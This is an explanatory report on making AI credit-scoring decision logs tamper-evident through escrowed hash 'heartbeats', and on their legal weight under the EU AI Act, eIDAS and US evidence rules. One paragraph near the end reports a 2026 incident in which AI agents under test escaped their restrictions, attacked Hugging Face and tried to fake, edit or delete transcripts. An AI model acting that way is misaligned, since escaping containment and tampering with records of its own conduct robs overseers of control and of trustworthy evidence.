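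If the lender's system is in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender should not rely on this exemption, because a regulator might treat a new version of the scoring model as a significant change. A lender that had relied on it would then have no records from the old version for an applicant to compare with the new one.

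### The unfinished logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) gives the voting period for an earlier draft as November 2025 to February 2026.

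According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The lender would not get that presumption from following ISO/IEC 24970 alone.

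Even with the presumption, the lender would have shown only that its logging system meets the Act's requirements, so an applicant could still argue that someone had altered record 6,204.

### Admissible, unchanged and true

Admitting record 6,204 means only that the court may consider it. The lender must then persuade the court that nobody has changed the record since the day of the decision, and can use heartbeat 90 to show this for the time after 15:00:02. The court must decide separately whether the applicant really entered an income of 42,000.

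An unchanged and accurate record may still describe an unlawful decision. Brömme points out that a company can accurately document a control that it designed badly or applied wrongly. For example, the lender's log might prove that an employee reviewed the refusal, but also that the employee approved it after looking at it for two seconds, so the review was probably worthless.

### What EU courts presume

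Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a court may not reject an electronic document solely because it is electronic, or a timestamp, archive or ledger solely because the provider lacks "qualified" status. The lender can therefore submit ordinary heartbeats, and the court decides how much weight to give them.

Qualified services carry legal presumptions, as EUR-Lex and Better Regulation set out. In practice, the party that disputes the presumed fact has to disprove it. For the lender's evidence, the presumptions leave some points open:

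| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What somebody still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the stamped data is intact | Who created the data, and when the AI made its decision |
| Archive | The data is intact and comes from the stated source, for as long as the archive has kept it | That the data was correct when it arrived |
| Ledger | The entries are intact and in the right order in time | Who made each entry, and whether it is true |

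A qualified ledger must be able to establish the origin of its entries, but the presumption does not cover origin. In this respect, an archive is better for the lender's heartbeats.

The lender's daily timestamp covers only one hash, that of the day's last heartbeat. No legal presumption applies to the calculation that links this hash to record 6,204, so an expert has to demonstrate it.

Qualified archives and ledgers are also new. Under the regulation, the Commission had until 21 May 2025 to set their technical standards, but its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025), which covers archives, dates from 16 December. Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen* lists the matching rules for ledgers as published the next day. The lender should check the EU's Trusted List for an approved archive before promising one to its regulator. Qualified timestamps are easier to obtain, and the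 UK's version of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) keeps the same presumption for them.

### Certified records in US federal courts

In a US federal court, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what they claim it is. Before December 2017, this often meant bringing an engineer to court. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence now allow a qualified person to certify the necessary facts in writing instead. The other side must get notice before the trial and a fair chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

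Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated. For record 6,204, the engineer in charge of the recorder would describe how it works and certify that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The person certifying the copy normally compares its hash with the original's.

A hash comparison under Rule 902(14) can show that a copy matches the original disk, but it can't replace a heartbeat because it doesn't detect changes made before the copying. If the lender lowers the income in record 6,204 after the complaint, and a technician who doesn't know about the change copies the log the next day, the hashes of the copy and the lender's disk will still match. The technician can honestly sign the certificate, and the court will receive an exact copy of an altered record. Only a comparison with heartbeat 90 would reveal the change.

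A properly certified record can still face other objections, such as that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker placed and labelled automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The court treated doubts about the machine's accuracy as a matter of authentication. The score of 540 is probably not hearsay either, for the same reason. An employee's note about a review is a human statement, so the lender would need an exception to the hearsay rule, such as the one for business records. A judge can refuse that exception if the circumstances suggest the record is untrustworthy, and a mismatch with heartbeat 90 would be a strong reason to do so.

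The lender might instead claim to have lost the record. If it destroyed the record to keep the applicant from using it in an expected lawsuit, and nothing can replace it, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the lender. The heartbeat and its record count would help prove that the record had existed.

### The SEC's rule for brokers

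Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to firms that trade securities, not to consumer lenders. But it is a useful comparison because it specifies how firms must store electronic records, which Article 12 does not.

A broker can store the records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since January 2023, it has been allowed to keep an audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to recreate the original record.

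The rule also provides for access if the firm does not cooperate. A broker that kept electronic records used to need an outside party that promised to give them to the SEC if the broker did not. The broker can now name one of its own senior executives instead. This is cheaper, but the executive works for the firm whose records are in question.

Neither form of storage requires the broker to deposit hashes with an outsider, so an administrator who altered both a record and its audit trail might leave no trace. A broker could make such changes detectable by including the audit trail in its heartbeats.

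### Disputed computer records so far

No authority can enforce Article 12 against a credit-scoring system before December 2027, but courts and investigators have already dealt with some of the same problems.

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers between 1999 and 2015 over shortfalls in Horizon, its accounting system. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the managers had little access to such evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the managers' knowledge. Heartbeats held by an outsider could have exposed changes to existing records, but not shortfalls that a bug had written into the accounts from the start.

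In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated credit decision about them. The case involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A lender could write such an explanation long after the decision, but if a heartbeat covers the original record, the court can compare the explanation with what the lender wrote down on the day.

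AI agents have also interfered with evidence about themselves. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and reported that the agents had limited success in faking tool calls. Brömme argues that outside commitments would have made records captured before the tampering harder to rewrite, though they would not have prevented the attack.

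### The evidence for decision 6,204

Suppose that this time the lender has altered nothing. The applicant claims to have entered an income of 52,000, and accuses the lender of changing it to 42,000 after the complaint. The lender should arrange for the court to receive the following:

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Record 6,204, the application and the model's raw output | Lender | What the lender recorded |
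| Inclusion proof of nine hashes | Lender | The record is under the root in heartbeat 90 |
| Heartbeats 89 and 90, with acknowledgements | Both escrow holders | The record entered the log after 14:50 and has not changed since 15:00:02 |
| Heartbeats 91 to 143 and the day's qualified timestamp | Escrow holders | Heartbeat 90 existed by the end of the day, even if both holders are dishonest |
| Log's registration and the history of its keys | Keeper of the public register | The log and the keys are the right ones |
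| List of missed heartbeats | Escrow holders | Whether any records stayed open to changes for longer |
| Results of the full check, with the software used | Independent expert | Whether the rest of the log is intact |
| Model version, lending rules and details of human oversight | Lender | How the lender made and supervised the decision |

The 54 heartbeats numbered 90 to 143 take up less than 12 kilobytes. The escrow holders should send the ones they hold directly to the court, so that the lender cannot choose which heartbeats arrive.

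An organization chart alone is not enough for the last row. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends naming the reviewer and documenting that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and how problems reach someone more senior.

No single witness can testify to all of this. The lender's engineer can explain how the recorder captured the application and who had access to it. An employee of each escrow holder can confirm when heartbeat 90 arrived and how the holder stored it, but knows nothing about the applicant. The independent expert can show that the record leads to the root in the heartbeat. A credit manager can explain the score and the lending rules. Only the applicant can testify from memory to the income they typed.

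The expert should make the calculation easy to follow, for example by changing the income from 42,000 to 52,000 in front of the judge, rerunning the check and showing that the result no longer matches the heartbeat. The court can then see that the applicant's version of the record is not the one the lender committed to.

### How an opponent could attack the evidence

The applicant's lawyer could accept that the record has not changed since 15:00:02 but argue that it was already wrong by then. The website might have altered the income before the recorder received it, or an employee might have changed it in the 6 minutes and 48 seconds before the deposit. The lender's best answer is the receipt sent with the refusal, which showed an income of 42,000. If the applicant read it and did not object until months later, the accusation is less convincing, though it could still be true.

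The lawyer could also question the escrow holders' independence by asking who owns them, how much the lender pays them, and whether they have ever failed to report a missed heartbeat. The lender can answer these questions with contracts and daily reports to the regulator. If one holder shares an owner with the lender, the other holder's copy and the qualified timestamp become much more important.

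The lawyer could also challenge the expert's software, since checking programs have accepted forged proofs before. The lender should have a second expert repeat the check with a program that somebody else wrote. The lawyer might add that the log's format comes from an expired internet draft with no official status. This is true but only slightly weakens the evidence, because the court can test the hashes under the format the lender registered before the dispute.

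After the announcement of December 2026, a lawyer may argue that someone could have forged the signatures. The best reply is the escrow holders' own records, along with any post-quantum signatures on the heartbeats. The lender should not tell the court that the cryptography is unbreakable, because a later discovery could discredit both the algorithm and the expert.

Claims about missing records are harder to answer. If the lawyer says the lender ran the application twice and logged only the second result, the lender will need evidence from outside the log, such as the credit bureau's list of enquiries.

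The lawyer may also demand more records than the lender offered, for instance to look for discrimination. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, one key can unlock a batch of 100 events. They acknowledge that their selective disclosure fails if a court orders the operator to hand over that key. The lender's separate keys avoid that problem, but a judge can still order the release of every record.

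The applicant's best strategy may be to accept the record as genuine and use it against the lender. If the record gives the reason for refusal as "income too low", the lender cannot replace it with a better reason at the hearing. If rerunning the model with a different postcode then produces an approval, the lender's own evidence will undermine its stated reason.
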